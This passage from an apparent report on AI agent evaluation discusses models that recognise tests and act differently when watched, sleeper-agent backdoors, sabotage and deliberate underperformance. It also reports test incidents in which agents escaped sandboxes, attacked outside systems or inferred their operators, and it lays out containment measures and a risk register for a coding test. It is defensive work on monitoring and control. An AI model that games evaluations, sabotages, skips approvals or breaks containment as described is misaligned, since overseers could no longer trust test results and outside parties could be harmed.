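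The model might well do the same in a real hospital. But the test can't show that, even with a protected scorer and a signed log, because the model chose its action partly by working out what the test was designed to measure. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, right or wrong, that it is being tested. It can corrupt the evidence without breaching any trust boundary, since the agent uses only information it is allowed to read.

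### Software that resists analysis

Computer security has dealt with a similar problem for decades. Analysts run a suspicious program in a sandbox to see what it does. Malware authors responded by making their malware (software written to cause harm) check for a sandbox first. If the program finds one, it crashes, stalls or imitates ordinary software, and it attacks only when it reaches a victim's computer. Analysts then made their sandboxes more realistic and malware authors improved their checks, but neither side has won.

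Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues (2026), in *Evasive Intelligence*, argue that evaluators of AI agents face the same problem as malware analysts. An agent's behaviour can depend on anything it observes about a test, because those observations are part of its input. They think an agent could plausibly behave differently in a test when it acts over many steps, can investigate its surroundings with tools, and benefits from appearing safe. Agent tests meet the first two conditions by design, and the third may hold when developers base release decisions partly on safety results.

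The paper contains no experiments of its own. It cites earlier work in which researchers trained "sleeper agents", models that behaved normally until a chosen trigger appeared in the prompt. The hidden behaviour remained after standard safety training. Because the researchers trained the models to behave this way deliberately, their work shows that such behaviour is possible but not that ordinary training produces it.

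### How often models recognise a test

Some recognition does arise in ordinary training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, examined a stage of OpenAI's o3 training that rewarded ability and came before any safety training. They ran successive versions of the model on alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend. The share of samples in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests. The share stayed at zero on tests of ability, so the model hadn't started to suspect alignment tests everywhere.

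These figures count only what the model wrote, which can change even if the model recognises tests just as often. In one scenario that tempts the model to falsify a log, the share of samples with reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between the end of that stage and release. Misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI's version of the post says it isn't yet clear whether the model had learned to act well for good reasons or had stopped writing such thoughts down. The same doubt applies to a newer result. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found stated awareness of being tested in 16% of GPT-5.6 Sol's samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5.

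Another approach is to show a model transcripts and ask which ones come from tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, did this with 12 models, using 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. Each transcript's score s is the share of questions on which the model answered that it came from a test. The researchers then calculated

AUROC = P(s_test > s_real) + ½ P(s_test = s_real),

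where s_test and s_real are the scores of a randomly chosen test transcript and a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each of the three commercial families the newest model scored highest.

The result depends on the set-up. The identity of the model that wrote the real transcripts explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, when it should have explained none. Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper limit on what a model would notice without being asked, provided that it answers honestly. They don't measure whether models act on what they notice.

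AISI gave Claude Opus 5 work as a research agent to see whether it would sabotage AI safety research, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reproduces the results. Opus 5 spontaneously mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.8% of ordinary runs and in 2.8% of runs that began in the middle of a sabotage attempt. But when AISI gave it pairs of transcripts and asked it to tell the real one from the artificial reproduction, it was right 95% of the time.

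| Model | Correct when asked to tell real from artificial | Actively continued a sabotage attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 95% | 0.1% |
| Mythos 5 | 88% | 13.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 86% | 0.8% |
| Mythos Preview | 84% | 1.7% |
| Opus 4.7 | 72% | 0.8% |

In the table, models that were better at recognising tests didn't consistently sabotage less. Mythos 5 was second best at recognition and sabotaged most, though Opus 5 was best at recognition and also behaved best. This is some evidence that recognition isn't the main reason for good behaviour, but five models that differ in many other ways are too few to be sure. AISI says it can't be confident that the good results represent how the model would behave in real use.

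Researchers can also look for signs of test recognition in a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that this activity differed between test prompts and real ones in all six models it examined. For Mythos 5, Anthropic compared two measures of internal activity with the model's own rating of how artificial a transcript seemed. All three could separate tests from real use, but they agreed only weakly about which tests were recognisable as tests. They may capture different kinds of awareness, or some may be poor measures.

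### From recognition to behaviour

Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are in a test. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that such statements affected how often the released o3 misbehaved, so the effect may differ between models or tests.

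A more direct method is to weaken the model's awareness of being tested and observe how its behaviour changes. In Mythos 5, Anthropic identified three patterns of internal activity that it associates with being tested or watched. It suppressed each one while the model went through 200 scenarios, chosen partly because the model often mentioned tests in them. For comparison, it also suppressed five patterns derived from unrelated sentences.

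Suppressing one of the three patterns clearly reduced talk of being tested and increased misaligned behaviour. The model more often accepted claims of authority it couldn't verify and skipped a required approval. In many of the most affected transcripts, it noted a concern in its reasoning and went ahead anyway. Anthropic suggests that awareness of being tested may help the model act on concerns more than it helps the model notice them.

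The other two patterns had smaller and less consistent effects, and some of the unrelated patterns changed misaligned behaviour by a similar amount. Anthropic also warns that suppressing a pattern may alter other traits, such as friendliness. The experiment is therefore moderate evidence that awareness made Mythos 5 look somewhat safer, but it is poor evidence of the size of that effect.

Anthropic saw a similar effect in Claude Opus 4.6 and offered a less worrying explanation, which thezvi quotes in the blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*. Checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model detects misuse, in which case it would also do this with real criminals. An evaluator could check this explanation by measuring how often the model identifies real users' misuse attempts as possible tests.

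### Where the analogy fails

Malware checks for a sandbox because someone programmed it to, but a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Training rewards high scores, and knowing how a task will be marked helps the model get them. A model that recognises a test isn't necessarily trying to deceive anyone. In the training stage that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied, reasoning about oversight appeared alongside both good and bad behaviour.

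Aonzo and colleagues say they don't claim that agents are malware. Their main point is that if an agent behaves differently in a test, the result is unrepresentative, whatever the agent's intent. But intent affects which remedies will last. A malware author studies the analyst's new sandbox and looks for a way around it, whereas a model with an accidental habit may have no reason to. Even so, Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that training a model not to express thoughts about being tested may teach it to hide them.

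The analogy is strongest where a particular result would benefit the model. In one of the o3 tests, the model learned that a high score would block its deployment. Its reasoning about being evaluated increased over the training stage, but there was no such increase in a version where a low score would block deployment. By release, the model took misaligned actions in 10.8% of samples, up from 1.7%. Anthropic looked for deliberate underperformance in 2,440 transcripts of Mythos 5's dangerous-capability tests and found no concerning cases in the final model, though an AI model did the first review.

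Evaluators also have an advantage over malware analysts, because they can change a model's internal activity and run the same scenario again. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in tests as it did with real users. Outside evaluators often can't make such adjustments, which is why Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) argues for access to models' internals.

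### Two opposite errors

Malware that detects a sandbox behaves harmlessly for a while. An agent that suspects it is being tested may become more careful, or less careful because it thinks nothing is at stake.

Suppose an agent suspects a test in a share q_T of test runs and a share q_R of real tasks. It causes harm at rate a when it suspects a test and at rate b when it doesn't. If tests and real tasks are otherwise alike, then

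- harm rate in tests = q_T·a + (1 − q_T)·b
- harm rate in real use = q_R·a + (1 − q_R)·b
- real rate − test rate = (q_T − q_R)(b − a).

Awareness therefore distorts the result only if the agent suspects tests at different rates in the two settings and also behaves differently when it does. Suppose the agent suspects a test in 80% of test cases (q_T) and 20% of real ones (q_R). If it causes harm in 1% of the cases where it suspects a test and 5% of the others, the harm rate is 1.8% in the test but 4.2% in real use. The evaluator may then approve a release that she should have stopped.

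If the two harm rates are reversed, the test shows 4.2% and the real rate is 1.8%. Although the test now overstates the harm, more than half of the real harm (1 percentage point of the 1.8) comes from the agent mistaking real tasks for tests. Some of the Claude models in Irregular's tests made this mistake, treating real companies as simulated. Anthropic also found that a helpful-only version of Mythos 5 justified helping with a dangerous biology task partly because it thought it was in an evaluation.

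Under the formula, awareness matters less when a model would be about as suspicious in real use as in the test. Anthropic points out that some emergencies are so strange that a model might suspect a test even if the emergency were real. In that case q_R would be nearly as high as q_T, and the test would be representative. Nobody can check this yet, because Anthropic lacks transcripts of comparable situations from real use.

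### What evaluators can borrow

Aonzo and colleagues first recommend that the threat model include the possibility that the agent recognises the test. The evaluator lists what the agent can observe, what it might gain from a particular result, and how it might then behave. She should also list the ways the agent could do harm if it wrongly believes that nothing is real, a risk that malware analysts have less reason to worry about.

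Their second recommendation is to run the same tasks in several versions of the harness and report the worst result, because an average can hide a version in which the agent behaves badly. But the worst of many results can be due to chance. If an agent's true harm rate is 2% in all ten versions, and each version gets 100 runs, there is a 78% chance that at least one version will have a measured harm rate of 4% or more. The evaluator should rerun the worst version before reporting its result.

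The versions also need to differ in substance. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests for Claude Haiku 4.5, which was better than publishing a flattering score. The set consisted of many similar variants of three scenarios, and the model had clearly recognised all three, so Anthropic didn't trust the results to represent real behaviour (quoted in Willison, 2025).

For irreversible actions, the paper recommends "shadow executions". Suppose an agent handles refunds for a shop. In the test, it uses a copy of the shop's payment system with invented customers. When it approves a refund, the copy returns a normal confirmation and updates the balance, but no money moves. Alternatively, the system can hold the refund until a person approves it. The evaluator then compares the agent's behaviour in this test and in an ordinary one. A large difference suggests that at least one of the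 two is unrepresentative.

The stand-in has to stay consistent for the whole run. If the agent checks the account an hour later, the refund should still be there. This takes work to build, and it may not be enough to keep the agent from recognising the test. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 showed the least awareness of being tested in scenarios based on real coding sessions, but on two of its three measures, awareness was still higher than in real sessions.

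Better imitations of real systems could also lead agents to mistake real systems for tests more often. An agent that has met many convincing imitations has more reason to think that a real payment system is fake. No experiment has tested this, but the possibility is a good reason to train and instruct agents to respect their limits whether or not they believe the consequences are real.

Aonzo and colleagues also advise treating an agent's investigation of its test environment as a warning sign, and limiting it through narrow permissions and caps on repeated requests. Such investigation is a sensible reason for someone to read the transcript, but it doesn't prove evasion, because agents also have ordinary reasons to look around. For example, o1-preview did so when its practice machine failed to start.

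Finally, they recommend repeating tests at unpredictable times after release, when real use can serve as a check on the earlier results. Anthropic says that its models' behaviour after release has tended to match what it expected from testing, which is some of the best evidence that test awareness hasn't badly distorted its results so far. In samples of OpenAI's own traffic, reviewers confirmed reasoning about grading or oversight in about 0.01% of internal coding conversations and 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns. Those rates are low, but they include only reasoning that the models wrote down. Checks after release can't replace realistic tests beforehand, because they come too late for anyone the agent has already harmed.

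## Guidance for evaluators, applied to one test

Suppose the coding agent from the insurance example is about to undergo its pre-release test. The evaluator asks it to produce a working attack on each of 500 programs with known weaknesses. The agent gets four attempts per program, so the test has 2,000 runs. It can use a command line and install packages, and it runs without its usual filters. Several organisations have published guidance relevant to this test, but no single document covers every part of it.

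### What the guidance covers

*Best Practice*, a July 2026 document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers question-and-answer tests. It is backed by institutes from nine countries and the European Union. It distinguishes these tests from agent evaluations, which it leaves out along with adversarial tests of safeguards, and it refers readers elsewhere for advice on sandboxes. The tests that went wrong in 2026 therefore fall outside its scope. Its advice to start with small runs, keep complete logs, and record the exact versions of the model and the code still suits the coding test.

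One document it refers to is NIST AI 800-2, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which the US standards body released as a draft in January 2026, with comments open until the end of March. The draft covers agents, but only in automated benchmark tests. Its three parts are about choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results, so it should help more against corrupted evidence than against an agent that escapes the test environment.

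For containment, UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* distinguishes three kinds of isolation. Tooling isolation limits which tools the agent has, host isolation protects the machine underneath, and network isolation controls what the agent can reach. The toolkit is free and offers sandboxes ranging from simple containers to virtual machines for high-risk tests. In each case the harness stays outside the sandbox and sends commands in. Hawk, METR's own evaluation software, also runs the harness outside the sandbox, and it keeps the credentials for the model out of the agent's environment. Under Hawk's strict setting, an evaluator who wants internet access must request it explicitly, which leaves a record of the choice.

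AISI was using its own toolkit well before July, but its agents still reached strangers because AISI had chosen to leave the network open. The toolkit can enforce a decision about internet access, but a senior owner and a technical lead have to make that decision for each test.

The guidance closest to the coding test is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices that the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published on October 16. The agencies use "super intelligence agents" to mean very capable agents that work on long tasks with little supervision. They recommend minimal permissions, a new machine for each run, a short list of permitted network addresses, and instructions that state the scope. They also say evaluators should expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".

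The agencies also define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the operator's "explicit or implicit" policies or controls. Because the definition includes implicit policies, it would cover AISI's agents, which attacked a stranger's project although no written rule mentioned the internet.

The definition excludes actions that an adversary instructed, for example through text planted in a web page. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, calls this exclusion a blind spot. The definition is harder to apply when one agent acts on a note left by another, because it isn't clear whether the agent that left the note counts as an adversarial source. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging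 Face after reading such notes, so an evaluator could argue either way about whether the definition covers most of that incident.

Irregular has promised a white paper on running security tests safely, including standards for internet access, but gave no publication date, according to The Record. The computer scientist Alan Woodward complained that, in its interim account, Irregular named no one responsible for the fixes and gave no criteria that an outsider could check.

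None of these documents binds the evaluator. The requirements in the table come from Anthropic's current terms for giving outside testers access to its models and from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that the code requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible.

| Threat class | Required | Recommended | Missing or unclear |
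|---|---|---|---|
| Excess access | A supervised escape attempt (Anthropic) | Minimal permissions, single-use machines, no unplanned channels between agents | A routine check of what ordinary settings reveal |
| External effects | No internet by default, with a check before each test (Anthropic) | A short address list behind a monitored gateway, and notice to victims | Advice for the victims |
| Damage to the evaluator's infrastructure | Nothing specific | Host isolation, and a fast way to stop agents | A place for accidents that break no rule |
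| Corrupted evidence | Validity and reproducibility (EU code) | Full logs, transcript review, scoring files out of reach | One rule for scoring runs that involved cheating |

The gap in the first row is easy to overlook. UK AISI gave an agent called OpenClaw a sandbox with almost no network access and asked it to find out where it was. The agent identified the institute, inferred the operator's full name, and worked out part of the cloud infrastructure. Some of this came from domain names in the network settings and security certificates, which most engineers wouldn't consider secret.

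Accidents are missing because the federal definition concerns actions that compromise a policy or a control. DeepSeek's agent that printed text endlessly arguably compromised neither, but an evaluator still needs to plan for output that fills the disk.

The guidance permits two answers for the last row. CAISI, part of NIST, suggests discarding runs with cheating if it is rare and marking them as failures if it is common. METR tried both rules on GPT-5.6 Sol and got very different time horizons, so the evaluator should choose a rule before seeing any scores.

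### Terms to settle with an outside tester

If the developer hires someone else to run the coding test, the two sides have to agree on who does what. In August 2026, after the AISI and Irregular incidents, OpenAI listed the points it would review in its own dealings with outside testers. They were headings for a review, and OpenAI attached no terms to them. For the coding test, the terms could be:

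- Scope: the agent may attack the one program assigned to its run, and nothing else that it can reach.
- Internet access: none. The tester supplies the packages from a local copy.
- Credentials: each run gets its own, which work only inside the test and expire when the run ends.
- Monitoring: the tester watches every run live. Turning off the agent's filters doesn't turn off the alerts.
- Stop conditions: either side can stop the test without asking the other.
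- Notification: the tester tells the developer and any affected outsider within 24 hours of suspecting harm, even if nobody knows the cause yet.

OpenAI's list also covers how to identify higher-risk evaluations. The coding test is clearly one, because the agent's task is to attack things and its filters are off.

SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* proposes another contract term. If the tester discovers three months later that an environment was faulty, the client should be able to find out whether its own runs used it. This requires a record of each run's version and configuration, and of who approved them. The Irregular case is a good argument for this term, because each laboratory depended on the supplier to tell it about the problem.

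Irregular also wants the parties to set rules in advance for sharing transcripts. A transcript from a security test may contain a developer's secrets and a victim's stolen data, so two companies that start negotiating after an incident will probably lose days.

### Whom to tell after an incident

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides for a May workshop, distinguishes formal reports to a designated authority from the continuing exchange of lessons among developers, researchers and governments. The October practices recommend that organisations do both, first meeting any legal duties that apply to them and then volunteering details of control incidents and near-misses to NIST and the NSA. The practices create no legal duty, but the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* predicts that they will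 become the benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably.

A break-in during a test can qualify as a cybersecurity incident under the US federal definition, which the agencies quote, even if the software responsible hasn't been released. The definition depends on what happens to an information system and doesn't mention whether the software was on sale. But the definition doesn't itself require anyone to report an incident.

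Whether an EU or US state law requires a report depends on whether it covers unreleased models, whether it binds the tester or only the developer, and how serious the harm must be. A law written for deaths or power cuts might not cover an agent that read a small company's customer list. The guidance documents don't resolve these questions for tests. The evaluator should get a lawyer's written answer before the first run, because a reporting deadline may start before she understands what happened.

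Victims may need to be told of a breach sooner than any authority does, because many organisations keep their logs for 90 days. According to TechRadar, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, and Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies. A victim told after 84 days would have six days to save the earliest records, and after four months those records may no longer exist.

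### A register for the coding test

The risk register below turns a threat model into a list of tasks. Each risk has a boundary, a check before the run, a signal to watch for, a condition for stopping and one owner. The thresholds are examples that an evaluator would adjust to her own machines.

| Risk | Boundary | Check before the run | Signal | Stop condition | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
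| Excess access: the agent finds a credential | Harness and sandbox | Search a sandbox for keys, names and internal addresses | Use of a decoy key | One use ends the run and cancels every key within its reach | Platform engineer |
| Excess access: agents exchange notes | One run and another | Have two dummy runs try to pass a file | One run's file appears in another | One exchange pauses all runs | Platform engineer |
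| External effects: the agent attacks a real system | Test network and internet | Try to get out, directly and through the package service; look up every invented name | A connection attempt to an unlisted address | One success pauses all runs | Security officer |
| External effects: the agent publishes something or contacts someone | Reading from a permitted service and writing to it | Try to upload a harmless file | Any upload | One success pauses all runs | Security officer |
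| Infrastructure damage: a run fills or crashes a shared machine | Run and host | Run a program that uses all the disk and memory it can get | Disk use, memory use, crashes | The run ends at its limit; a crash pauses that host | Platform engineer |
| Corrupted evidence: the agent alters the scorer or the logs | Agent and scorer | Submit an empty answer; try to edit the scorer's files | A changed fingerprint | One change voids the run and pauses scoring | Test lead |
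| Corrupted evidence: the agent copies a solution or uses a different weakness | Task files and solutions | Search the task for leftover solutions | A pass that differs from the intended attack | The result waits until a person has read the run | Task author |
| Corrupted evidence: the task is impossible | The assigned task and everything around it | Run the known solution that day; test the command for giving up | The target stops responding, or the agent reports a fault | The run ends without penalty; a second report suspends the task | Task author |
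| All four classes: the monitor fails | Agent and monitor | Trigger a false alarm and time the response | No signal from the monitor | Five minutes of silence pauses all runs | Security officer |

The decoy key is what the agencies call a canary, a planted item that reveals when an agent is operating outside its intended limits. The last row also follows their advice. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies want a policy for shutting agents down when a monitor stops working or someone tampers with it.

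A signal pauses all 2,000 runs if other runs could have the same problem, and otherwise pauses only the run it came from. If one agent finds an open connection, every agent has one, and others may already be using it. A copied solution affects one result, so the rest of the test can continue while someone reads the transcript.

The row on impossible tasks may deserve the most work. If 30–40% of the coding test's tasks were impossible, as may be the case in ExploitGym, agents would have no honest way to succeed on 150 to 200 of the 500 tasks, which would account for 600 to 800 runs. Running a known solution for each task removes this problem, but it also excludes tasks that nobody has solved yet.

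The agent's instructions need as much care as the machines. CAISI recommends stating "all and only the rules that evaluators intend to enforce". In its revised prompt for CVE-Bench, it tells the agent that an attack through any weakness other than the intended one will count as a failure (NIST publishes both the old and new wording). The coding test could use that rule almost unchanged.

The agencies recommend replaying the agent's actions against the repaired controls after an incident, before restarting. This is worthwhile, but a replay tests only the route the agent took before, and OpenAI's agents soon got out of the rebuilt package service. The evaluator should therefore also repeat the supervised escape attempt. The agencies sensibly advise using AI agents for such attempts only where a mistake can't harm critical systems.

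### How likely is an incident in 2,000 runs?

If each run independently has a probability p of causing an incident, the chance of at least one in N runs is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Some values for p come from the incidents of 2026. The first row of the table uses Anthropic's count of intrusions in its security tests, the second uses the upper limit Irregular gives for its own tests, and the third uses GPT-5.6 Sol's record in AISI's July test.

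| Rate per run | Chance in a pilot of 20 runs | Chance in 2,000 runs | Expected number in 2,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 in 141,006 | 0.09% | 8% | 0.09 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 18% | 0.2 |
| 1 in 35 | 44% | Practically 100% | 57 |

The table is of little use as a forecast because its answers range from "probably not" to "dozens of times". Its rates measure different things, since Anthropic counted only intrusions into real systems and AISI counted any unsanctioned action. Each rate is specific to one combination of model, tasks, instructions, network and time limit, and it also depends on how hard someone looked for incidents afterwards.

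Suppose that 20 of the 500 coding tasks are broken, that agents stuck on them leave their scope in 5% of runs, and that agents on the other tasks never do. The test would have four incidents on average, a rate of 0.2%. That rate would be badly wrong for another evaluator who had repaired all her tasks and should expect no incidents, or for one who had 100 broken tasks and should expect 20.

A clean record is also weaker evidence than it looks. If n independent runs produce no incident, the 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

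(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

After a clean pilot of 20 runs, p could still be as high as about 14% (the approximation gives 15%). A pilot can help her catch a broken set-up, but she learns almost nothing from it about rare harm. After 2,000 clean runs, the upper bound on p is 0.15%, or 1 in 667. At that rate, a second test of the same size would have a 95% chance of at least one incident.

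The evaluator would need about 600,000 runs without an incident to show, from the run count alone, that a 2,000-run test has less than a 1% chance of an incident. At $10 per run, AISI's average for its long security runs, those would cost $6 million. Checking whether the connection is closed takes a few minutes and covers every run, provided that it stays closed.

These calculations assume that the runs are independent. In the coding test they are not, even if the agents never communicate, because four attempts at the same task share the same faults. In the extreme case where all four always go the same way, the test has only 500 independent trials. At Anthropic's rate, the chance of any incident then falls from 8% to 2%, but an incident would occur in all four attempts. The upper bound on the incident rate after a clean test rises from 0.15% to 0.6%.

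Communication between agents can raise the risk much further. Suppose getting out requires two discoveries, such as a password and the address of the server it opens, and each agent has a 1% chance of making each discovery. An agent working alone makes both in 1 run out of 10,000, so the chance that anyone gets out in 2,000 runs is 18%. If the agents can read one another's notes, one can find the password and another the address. Among 2,000 agents, both discoveries are almost certain, even though the agents are no more capable or less careful than before. This is why the register pauses every run when two agents exchange a file, even if the file looks harmless.

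### What the precautions cost

The coding test loses little realism by running offline. The target programs and the tools fit on a local machine, and CAISI found that its agents used the internet mostly to install packages. The agents also consulted documentation and, for cryptography puzzles, a public database of factored numbers. An evaluator can copy at least the documentation. Irregular's argument that realistic tests sometimes need the internet is more persuasive for a simulated campaign against a whole company than for an attack on one program.

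Time is a harder problem because Irregular's tests typically have to finish within 48 to 72 hours. Most of the checks in the register don't need the new model, so the evaluator can do them before it arrives, and only the supervised escape attempt has to wait. She should still repeat the quick checks just before the start, since somebody can register a domain or change a setting in the meantime.

False alarms take time as well. According to Irregular, existing monitoring tools flag most of the legitimate attacks in a security test. If a monitor raised a false alarm in only 1% of the 2,000 runs, and each alarm paused the whole test for half an hour, the pauses would take 10 hours, about a fifth of a 48-hour job. An evaluator losing that much time may start to ignore the alarms. The whole test should therefore pause only for signals that should never occur in a closed test, such as a successful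 outside connection, while a doubtful passage in a transcript should pause only the run it came from.

At AISI's average, the runs would cost about $20,000. Auditing each one with AI models would add $10,000 to $20,000 at BenchShield's prices. Some of the rest is cheaper than it was, because the sandboxing toolkit is free and UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* makes more of the institute's methods public, including how to audit calls to model providers. But someone still has to be awake to respond to alarms overnight, and a small evaluator may not have anyone to do this.

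The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science acknowledges that independent evaluators often have limited resources, but doesn't specify which practices they should prioritize. For the coding test, a reasonable order is to close the network and check it by trying to get out, separate the runs from one another, move the scorer out of the agent's reach, and confirm that the tasks have solutions. Live review by AI models can come next, because it depends on judgement and costs money on every run. An evaluator who can't do the first four should not run this test with the filters off.

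Strict terms also affect who can test models. Developers can withhold models from evaluators who don't meet their conditions, and even AISI, a government institute, did not get one of Anthropic's models after its July incident. If only two or three companies can afford the precautions, more laboratories will buy the same tests from the same suppliers, and one faulty environment will affect more of them.

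Without the precautions, the burden falls on strangers, as it did on the maintainer of myNetwork. The evaluator is the first to pay for the precautions, but it would be fairer for the developer to pay for most of the containment, since it supplies an agent without filters and profits from the release, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. A developer could also lend its own secured environment to the evaluator. That would save a small organisation a great deal of money, but the evaluator would have to rely on the logs of the company whose model it is testing.
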